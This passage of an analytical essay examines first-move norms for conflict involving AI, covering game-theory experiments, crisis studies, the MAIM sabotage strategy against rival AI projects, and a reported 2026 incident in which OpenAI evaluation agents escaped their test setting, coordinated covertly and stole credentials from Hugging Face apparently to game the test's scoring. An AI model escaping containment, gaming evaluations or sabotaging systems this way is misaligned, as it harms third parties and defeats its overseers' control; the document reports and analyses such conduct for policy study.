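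Nowak and Sigmund also found that generous strategies could take hold only after a strict retaliator had spread. In their computer simulation of 100 strategies, the more successful ones multiplied. Strategies that nearly always attacked took over at first, and they stayed dominant unless the initial mix included a strict retaliator like tit for tat. When it did, tit for tat eventually drove out the attackers, and a more generous version then replaced it.

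Contrition is another way to end a feud. A contrite player that has attacked by mistake accepts one reprisal without hitting back. In the example above, A would cooperate in round 4, and the feud would end. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better against players that have.

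Contrition works only if the player that made the mistake knows it did. If B retaliates because of a false alarm, A has nothing to be sorry for and will regard the reprisal as an unprovoked attack. A government whose AI agent has attacked someone without its knowledge is in much the same position until it investigates. The government may also find it politically impossible to accept a public reprisal without retaliating. An early admission through a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up could help, because the two sides might then agree on compensation instead of a reprisal.

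### What people do when they know mistakes happen

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people handle errors. They paired 384 volunteers by computer at a Harvard laboratory. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games averaged about eight rounds, and no two people played each other twice. Cooperating cost a player 2 units (about seven cents) and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session.

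In most sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and in the others one in sixteen or none. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. They could therefore be contrite about their own errors, but had to guess whether a partner's hostile move was an error they should forgive.

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after retaliating |
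|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 4 units | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 units | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 units | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 units | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 units | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The figures come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. The paper gives two different percentages for one entry in the first row, but both are far below the percentages for the larger benefits.

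When the benefit was only 3 units, defecting in every round was the only equilibrium, and it was also the most common strategy and earned the most. With larger benefits, cooperative strategies earned more. Many players wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection, and this was usually sensible. Suppose four partners in five always try to cooperate, the fifth always tries to defect, and one move in eight is reversed by error. A player who sees cooperation and then a defection should still be 80 per cent sure that the partner is trying to cooperate. A second defection in a row lowers that to 36 per cent.

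The paper's title, "Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive", somewhat overstates how forgiving the players were. They were slow to retaliate, but when errors were common, most of those who had started retaliating did not quickly stop. Some used tit for two tats, while others waited for two or three bad rounds and then never cooperated again. Few used ordinary tit for tat, which had been the most common cooperative strategy in most earlier experiments without errors. Players could have exploited those using tit for two tats by defecting every other round, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant number doing so.

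Players were at least as patient when one move in sixteen went wrong as when one in eight did, which surprised the researchers. The main experiment seems reliable, since FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records a successful repeat in 2016. But the players knew the exact error rate, and no error could ruin them. A government that discovers an intrusion doesn't know how often its rival's systems malfunction or how bad the next attack could be.

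### How states answer the act that starts a crisis

Evidence from real crises is less encouraging about restraint. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, a study for the US military's Strategic Command, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They recorded whether the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's next move were violent. They confirmed five of eighteen predictions about when these acts would bring a peaceful reply.

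A non-violent challenge was more likely to get a non-violent response if the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that a strong state can hold back without looking weak. In one exception, Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that briefly crossed into its airspace in 2015.

A first-move norm mostly concerns the defender, and the results for defenders were weaker. Neither high military spending nor many alliances reliably helped a restrained defender get a restrained reply. The challenger's situation seemed to matter more. A challenger was more likely to answer restraint with restraint if it had a good human rights record, or if it had an ally with many other commitments, since such an ally would not want it to start a reckless war.

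States were also more likely to answer violence with violence when little was at stake, though the researchers had not predicted this pattern and call it speculative. In 36 crises, the challenge, the response and the counter-response were all violent even though the states involved saw no grave threat. Many of these were border clashes, where each side may have felt free to hit back because neither expected a wider war.

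We can learn little from these results about how hard a state should respond, because the researchers classed each act only as violent or non-violent, so a few shells fired across a border count the same as a full invasion. The crises also include only challenges that governments chose to make, so strong states may have met with restraint partly because they picked their opponents carefully.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

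On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May India bombed nine sites it described as militant camps, and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagreed about how many. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and artillery, and by 10 May each was striking the other's air bases. Perry World House describes the conflict as a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers.

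The conflict ended the same day, after senior officers from the Indian and Pakistani armies spoke by telephone. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two countries had settled the matter directly. Each accused the other of violating the ceasefire that night, but the fighting soon died down.

India and Pakistan disagreed about who had made the first move. India held Pakistan responsible for the gunmen, while Pakistan regarded the bombing as the start of the conflict, so both could present everything they did as a reply. India kept to its distinction between militant camps and military targets for about a day, then attacked Pakistani air defences. Neither army invaded and neither country used nuclear weapons, so the more conspicuous limits held, as Schelling would have expected. But fear of nuclear war, American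 pressure and both governments' ability to claim success may each have helped to stop the fighting, and one case cannot show which mattered most.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to admit the error publicly. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. It could wait for an explanation because the missile had done little damage, no others followed and the two countries were not in a crisis. It might have reacted very differently during the May 2025 crisis.

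### When a victim cannot afford to forgive

The forgiveness formula assumes that the players will always meet again. Let *w* be the probability of another round. A cheat then suffers a reprisal only if the game continues, so the condition for deterring a single attack becomes

3*w*(1 − *q*) ≥ 2.

When the chance of another round, *w*, is 7/8, as it was for the Harvard players, the victim's chance of forgiving an attack, *q*, can be at most about 24 per cent if attacks are to be deterred. If *w* falls to 2/3, deterrence requires the victim to retaliate every time. Below 2/3, even certain retaliation of the same size does not deter the attack.

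An attack can prevent another round by destroying the victim or its ability to respond. A nuclear strike that disarms a country is therefore much closer to the one-shot game than to the repeated one. If the country expected the strike and wrongly chose to wait, it would have no chance to correct the mistake. Most computer intrusions are at the other extreme, since both sides survive and will meet again. Other attacks fall in between because the victim could survive one but perhaps not two, such as an attack that crashes an air traffic control system.

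A government can make more attacks forgivable by keeping backups, spare equipment and forces that would survive a first attack. As in the first-strike game, a side that can absorb an attack risks less by waiting.

### When machines answer

Automation increases the number of reprisals two sides can exchange before anyone discovers a mistake. Suppose investigators need three days to establish that a malfunctioning program caused an attack. In that time, two governments that exchange one reprisal a day would exchange three, while two programs that exchange one a minute would exchange 4,320.

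Small errors in the size of each response also compound faster. If each blow is 10 per cent harder than the last, the third reprisal is a third stronger than the original attack, which people might tolerate. The fiftieth is more than a hundred times as strong, and programs could reach it within an hour. If each side answered 10 per cent more softly, the fiftieth reprisal would have less than 1 per cent of the original force. Responding slightly less forcefully than the attack seems to deserve is therefore a useful precaution when neither side can measure damage exactly.

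Another precaution is a forced pause. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. A military could similarly let its programs block an intruder immediately but make them wait for a person's approval before striking back.

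Perry World House expects militaries to integrate AI slowly enough that agreements reached now could still shape systems that will keep changing for years, so rivals may have time to negotiate pauses similar to trading halts. But no one can impose a pause on two hostile armies the way an exchange can halt every trader at once. Each side would have to trust the other to pause, unless its forces could survive whatever the other did in the meantime.

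## Whether building advanced AI can count as a hostile act

A pause before retaliating helps only a government that can still retaliate afterwards. If a rival's AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, the rival's first hostile act might be impossible to answer. The rival might not even need to commit one, since a state that could plainly win any war can get its way by making demands. A government that believed this would want to stop the rival's AI project while the rival was still only training models, but a first-move norm forbids using force at that stage.

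### Why the first attack may come too late

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They focus mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead could be worth five years of research at the old pace.

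The leading state might use its lead to locate the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an effective missile defence. This would take away the second-strike capability that made waiting safer in the earlier first-strike example. The other side's forces would become vulnerable even though no one had attacked them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a state might lose control of its own superintelligence, which could then harm everyone, even if the state had no hostile intent. A rule of waiting for a hostile act gives other countries little protection against a reckless state, even one they know means well.

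These dangers depend partly on whether one state can get far enough ahead. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one can. China was then only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Nuclear powers could also protect their weapons against AI-enabled attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that there may be no single step at which AI becomes decisive, so a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Loss of control would be dangerous even if the lead were small.

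### The commitment problem

The leading state could promise not to exploit its advantage. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such a promise may fail to prevent a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield 10 this year and 90 over all later years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income. Each state has an even chance of winning today, so each can expect 40 from a war. By next year, however, one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The weaker state could then expect to win only 9 from a war that costs it 10, so the stronger one could keep everything. The most the rising state can give up before then is this year's 10. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now, even though an equal split without war would give each side 50. The rising state would promise that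 split, but next year it would have no reason to honour it.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), stressed that the shift in power must be large and fast to cause a war in this way. If the rising state's chance of winning rose to only 55 per cent, the declining state could take up to 10 now and count on 30.5 next year. The total of 40.5 is slightly more than the 40 it could expect from fighting, so a deal is possible. An intelligence recursion, if it worked as feared, would bring a much larger shift.

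*Demonstrating Restraint* looked for commitments that would still bind a dominant state, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds them hard to imagine. Delaney also points out that if a few Chinese warheads survived, even a dominant United States might lose some of its cities by trying to overthrow China's government. It would then have a reason to keep a promise not to try, and China would have less reason to attack first.

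In the territorial example, power shifts whatever anyone does, but a government chooses to start a weapons programme, so the threat of attack may deter it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argued that if rivals could see a programme clearly, a credible threat would stop it without war. War becomes possible when a state can hide its programme. That state may be tempted to cheat, and a suspicious rival may attack a state that has not cheated, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

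In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a nuclear weapons programme that takes an uncertain time to succeed. A rival with imperfect intelligence can tolerate the programme while success seems distant, but becomes more willing to attack as success seems nearer. It may still attack a programme that has stalled, or be surprised when one succeeds. On this reasoning, a state with a harmless AI project benefits from letting rivals see it.

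### What it is worth to wait and learn

Waiting gives a government time to learn what its rival intends, but the rival's project may become harder to stop. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival would use an AI advantage against it, causing a loss of 100. Sabotage now has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and costs 15 whether it works or not. Sabotage is worth

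0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 5.

If the government waits until it knows the rival's intent, it pays for sabotage only if the rival is hostile. As long as sabotage would still work half the time, waiting is worth

0.4 × (0.5 × 100 − 15) = 14.

But if the chance of success has fallen to 0.1 by then, sabotage would save an average of 10 and lose 15, so the government would not attempt it, and waiting would have gained it nothing. Waiting is better than striking now if the later chance of success is above 0.275.

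A government is unlikely to learn a rival's intent for certain. Suppose its intelligence would correctly identify 80 per cent of hostile rivals but also mistake 20 per cent of peaceful ones for hostile. Waiting is then worth 9.4 if sabotage would still have a 50 per cent chance of working later, and it is better than striking now if that chance is above about 36 per cent. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it would have reason to wait only if sabotage was going to become easier or cheaper.

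A first-move norm requires a government to wait longer than this, until its rival has acted, even if it is already sure that the rival is hostile. On these numbers, keeping the norm is better than immediate sabotage only if the government would still have more than a 27.5 per cent chance of stopping its rival after the first attack. The chance would have to be higher if that attack did serious damage. A government can reasonably hope for such a chance against most weapons, but not against a truly decisive advantage. The case against waiting is therefore sound if its premise is true. The dispute is over how likely such an advantage is and whether anyone would recognise it in time.

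A government can also improve its later chances without using force, by keeping its own AI close behind its rival's and making its nuclear forces harder to find.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a decisive advantage could produce a kind of stability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both. They argue that a state with far superior AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether or not it could control the AI. They also expect that the rivals would see the danger coming and could disable the project more easily than its owner could defend it. Expecting sabotage, no state would try for dominance.

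They describe a ladder of possible actions against an AI project. The right-hand column applies the first-move norm to each rung.

| Rung | Examples | Does the norm allow it before an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, hacking its staff's phones | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Theft, yes; wrecking chips, no |
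| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants | Not if it causes physical damage |
| Physical attack | Missiles against data centres or power plants | No |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to other assets | No, though a threat alone is not force |

A state that followed the norm could still take many of the less escalatory steps, but its threats to go further would not be credible because everyone would expect it to hold back.

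Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect its AI project from attack. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They want governments to agree not to build such defences, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also want data centres built far from cities, and better cyberweapons so that states can disable a rival's project without using missiles.

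### What rivals could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals would notice a dangerous project in time. He points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A breakthrough could also come too fast for rivals to respond, or from a laboratory they were not watching. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

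The same weaknesses could produce false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This resembles the fear between Schelling's homeowner and burglar, but destroying a rival's data centres does not stop the rival from destroying yours, unless its hackers and missiles depend on them. The advantage of striking first should therefore be smaller than it is between vulnerable nuclear forces.

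Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage on suspicion makes each mistake more dangerous. Their better argument is that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a data centre and report only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets.

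*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes using a threat to obtain inspections as circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Satellite photographs might support a crude threat at first. But the threatened state cannot assume that admitting inspectors will protect it, since Iraq was invaded in 2003 after admitting them.

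### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested one red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, because AI that can write software by itself may be only a short step from such a fleet. Developers will also approach the line gradually, with no single advance large enough to seem worth fighting over. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

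Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and countries seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research, whereas a ruined power grid is obvious to everyone.

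MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Outsiders could monitor these activities much more easily. However, ordinary businesses use the same chips, so outsiders could infer little about a state's intentions from its crossing an early line. Lines that are easier to monitor are also likely to be further from anything that resembles an attack.

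### Whether sabotage would be enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be as effective as nuclear retaliation, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage, and that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the vulnerable Iranian centrifuges. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

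If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a determined state. A state should still attempt a project that costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, unless sabotage would stop it more than 90 per cent of the time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. A state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well risk the sabotage.

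Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against such a state, because defending the project would take money away from research. If the state kept refusing inspections under growing pressure, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. That evidence is less reliable than they suggest, because a state with a peaceful project might also refuse if it feared the inspectors were spies. Delaney mentions another way sabotage could work without destroying anything. A saboteur could hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have, and the owner might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons.

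Wildeford and Delaney also see the difficulty of attributing AI attacks as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need attribution, since a project stops whether or not its owner knows who stopped it. But they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a state that it has gone too far. Sabotage cannot warn a state that mistakes it for a software fault. If the state recognises the sabotage but blames the wrong country, the warning could start a conflict with that country.

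### The danger of escalation

Sabotage could itself provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might fear nuclear retaliation if it sabotaged an American project, given the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review. The United States could encourage this fear by promising massive retaliation and hiding and fortifying its data centres. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

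Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and spies, rivals could stop them only with missiles. A government might then wrongly conclude that a data centre was training a dangerous model, and risk nuclear war by attacking it. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let a state train frontier models without huge data centres, leaving its rivals with no obvious target.

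Even a small risk of nuclear war can make the expected value of immediate sabotage negative. In the example above, immediate sabotage was worth 5. If it also carried a 1 per cent chance of a war with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would rise from 15 to 25 and its value would fall to −5. Waiting to learn the rival's intent would still be worth 10 if sabotage still worked half the time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot tell whether the risk from deterrence or from a race is greater. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a temporary measure. They hope it would hold off superintelligence for some years while states developed ways to verify an agreement.

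### Racing to deploy first

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model to argue that the danger of losing control of advanced AI would not be enough, without a threat of sabotage, to make every state cautious. Tan uses "preemption" in the economic sense of deploying a technology before a competitor does, which involves no attack.

Suppose deploying an advanced AI costs 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that it works safely and gives its owner 50, and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 200. The state that deploys first can expect

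0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10.

The other state gets no prize but shares the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −40. Each state would rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A larger catastrophe does not change this preference, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount. Tan calls the range of AI values that produce this situation the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the loss from the catastrophe were 400, the upper limit would rise to 112.5.

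The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If the rival will deploy only with probability *p*, the average loss from waiting is 40*p*, and going first is better only if *p* is above 25 per cent. Doubling the loss from the catastrophe raises that threshold to 62.5 per cent, so the size of the danger then matters. The threshold is very similar to the one in the first-strike game. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who consider states that have not yet begun to race and find that a great enough danger can make mutual restraint stable.

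A penalty that falls only on the first developer to deploy would reduce the temptation to go first, even during a race. Tan suggests a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, an expected penalty of 30 would remove the advantage of going first. A credible threat of sabotage could have the same effect, as could a guarantee that the loser would receive 37.5 per cent of the prize.

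Some of the most worried governments may also be the most eager to race. If a government thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points less likely than its rival's to cause the catastrophe, it sees a further benefit of 20 in deploying first. Inspections alone may not solve this. Tan expects them to calm a race while both sides are far from success, but a state that learned its rival was almost ready might rush to deploy an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefits.

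### Whether states would go to war over AI

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

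The first of these reasons is weaker now that the two governments hold talks on advanced AI, although the talks do not mean that leaders on either side expect AI to decide who dominates the world. The nuclear danger is a much stronger reason for doubt. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it held back and China tested a bomb in 1964.

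Rendall and colleagues think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so it might do so again to prevent a decisive disadvantage. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so the balance of power is also hard to judge, and both sides might expect to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney suggests that if fighting had already begun there, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

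Delaney gives rough probabilities for three steps, assuming the United States is ahead. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If it does, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The combined chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much MAIM depends on several uncertain judgements all being right. Even at 80 per cent for each step, the combined chance would be only 51 per cent.

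### Training as an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

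Calling AI training a hostile act would not make the threat imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts, but action against a threat that is not yet imminent is usually called prevention. The label would also be easy to abuse. American and Chinese companies are both training frontier models, so each government could claim that the other had moved first. A first-move norm that treated training as a hostile act would permit either side to attack at any time.

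Walzer's exception for an arms build-up that breaks an agreed limit offers a narrower possibility. If the United States and China had agreed not to let AI systems conduct AI research without human supervision, and inspectors found a hidden data centre where AI systems were doing so, the discovery would be much better evidence of a dangerous intention than any count of chips. The breach still would not be a hostile act, and by itself it would not meet the rest of Walzer's test. But other governments could check it themselves, and could respond at first by cutting off chip supplies or demanding that the data centre shut down.

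## AI systems and their developers as the other party

If a hidden data centre broke an agreement, others could warn or bargain with the government behind it. But an AI agent may attack without any government or person having decided that it should. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to realise it.

### Three questions about one attack

A hostile act by an AI agent raises the questions of which system did it, who is answerable for that system, and whether any person intended the act. In the Hugging Face case, the answers came at different times, and some rest on better evidence than others.

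Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had spent a weekend inside part of the company's network, reaching some internal datasets and taking credentials. The company had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It did not know which AI model had powered the agents, but supposed that someone had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

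Neither guess was right. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and the next day it said publicly that the incident had happened during a model evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes it mainly to an internal-only research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

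Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It had to use an open model on its own machines because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. But even after reconstructing every step, the company could not tell who the intruders were, because only OpenAI had the records that connected the attack to its test.

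There is no single answer to the question of who carried out the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI had to amend its first report to add that the agents had used four accounts on outside services and that its Astra model was not involved.

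It is much clearer who was answerable. OpenAI built the model, set the test and was supposed to keep the agents isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. A company can be answerable for ignoring such warnings without having wanted the attack. OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue) as of security.

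The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the test. METR concluded in August that they seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were pursuing their assigned task by means nobody had approved.

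This evidence is fairly strong, but most of it comes from OpenAI's own records. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the warning signs in the weeks before it, so outsiders have examined the question of intent more thoroughly than that of negligence.

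### What a duty to wait would have meant

If the victim had been a government agency that already suspected a rival state, a skilled, automated theft of credentials would have fitted that suspicion well. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still describe the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent system.

A duty to wait for attribution would have delayed any retaliation by five days, the time between the disclosure and OpenAI's public statement. In that time the agency could have done everything that Hugging Face did to secure its network. If it had retaliated on 16 July, it would have punished a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

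The wait was this short because OpenAI investigated and then admitted its findings. A less honest developer might have kept quiet, leaving the government with the same suspicion for months. The government would then have needed to properly weigh the possibility that nobody had ordered the attack. If it was 80 per cent sure that its rival was guilty and had considered only criminals as an alternative, allowing a 20 per cent chance of a runaway agent would lower its confidence to 64 per cent before any further evidence.

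Identifying OpenAI would not have justified force against the United States either. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a private company's act counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled the act, or later adopted it as its own. The victim could still sue the company, file a criminal complaint or ask the US government to make the company pay.

In another case the victim really was a state. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Such access is not a use of force, so a first-move norm would have ruled out a forcible response. The delay mattered for defence, because a government cannot close a route it does not know about. It could also have made attribution harder. If Australian investigators had found the traces in August,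 during a dispute with another country, they would have had to answer all three questions without help from those who knew what had happened.

Prompt reporting by developers would therefore help more in such cases than a rule about force. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning only after someone has reported the incident to one of the two governments.

### Why regulation is not a first move

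Even if a government may not use force against a developer before a hostile act, it can still regulate the developer. Aviation authorities inspect a new airliner before it carries passengers, and nobody regards this as an attack on the manufacturer. A government can similarly require a licence to train the most capable models, send auditors into a laboratory, or order a company to report when its agents escape from a test. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law California passed in 2025 requires companies to test whether frontier models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

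Criminal law also applies before harm occurs. In much of the United States, a person who intends a crime and takes a substantial step toward it is guilty of an attempt, even if nobody gets hurt. This would apply to someone preparing to release an AI agent against a hospital. It would rarely apply to a careless developer, because attempt generally requires intent. Regulators therefore have to use licences and inspections to deal with carelessness.

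Regulation also rests on force, since an inspector who cannot get in may come back with the police, but it creates little of the fear that drives two armed rivals to strike early. The developer knows the rule beforehand, can avoid any force by complying, and can challenge the order in court. It also gains nothing by attacking the inspectors first. If a government blew up a company's data centre without a hearing, that would be an attack, even if the government called it enforcement.

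However, governments cannot regulate developers in other countries. The United States can license OpenAI but not a laboratory in Shanghai, which is why the proposals for sabotage and for agreed limits concern foreign projects.

### Private violence against developers

Some people believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Accepting that forecast does not make attacking the people who build AI self-defence, though a few may conclude that it does.

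Self-defence normally requires an imminent attack. Engineers training a model are not about to kill anybody, and any later catastrophe would depend on many decisions by other people. A defender of violence could reply, as Walzer does for states, that imminence is the wrong test if waiting would remove the last chance to act. But that reply requires good evidence that this is the last chance, which nobody has while legislatures, courts, regulators and the companies' own employees can still intervene.

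An American appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Protesters who had disrupted a tax office claimed that they had acted out of necessity to stop American involvement in El Salvador's civil war. The court reasoned that their protest could not have stopped the policy and that Congress could always have changed it. Both reasons apply more strongly to someone who injures people.

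A private attacker also has no authority to decide who should be punished. If a sincere belief in future danger were enough to justify an attack, someone who thought AI would cure most diseases could claim the same right to attack those trying to delay it.

Violence would also be very unlikely to work. Several companies in more than one country are developing the same technology, and their knowledge would survive the loss of one employee or building. *D*, the loss that a strike would avert in the earlier formula for striking first, is therefore close to zero, however certain the attacker is of disaster, while the harm to the victims is immediate. An attack would probably also make laboratories more secretive and discredit peaceful critics.

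Safety organisations have rejected such violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, condemned the April 2026 petrol bomb attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI broke with a co-founder whom it accused of assaulting another member and renouncing nonviolence, and it warned the police and AI companies about him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban. He has also said clearly that he opposes violence by individuals. His proposal for governments is disputable, but it at least relies on public law and on states that can enforce it everywhere.

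### Why humans and AI systems might each strike first

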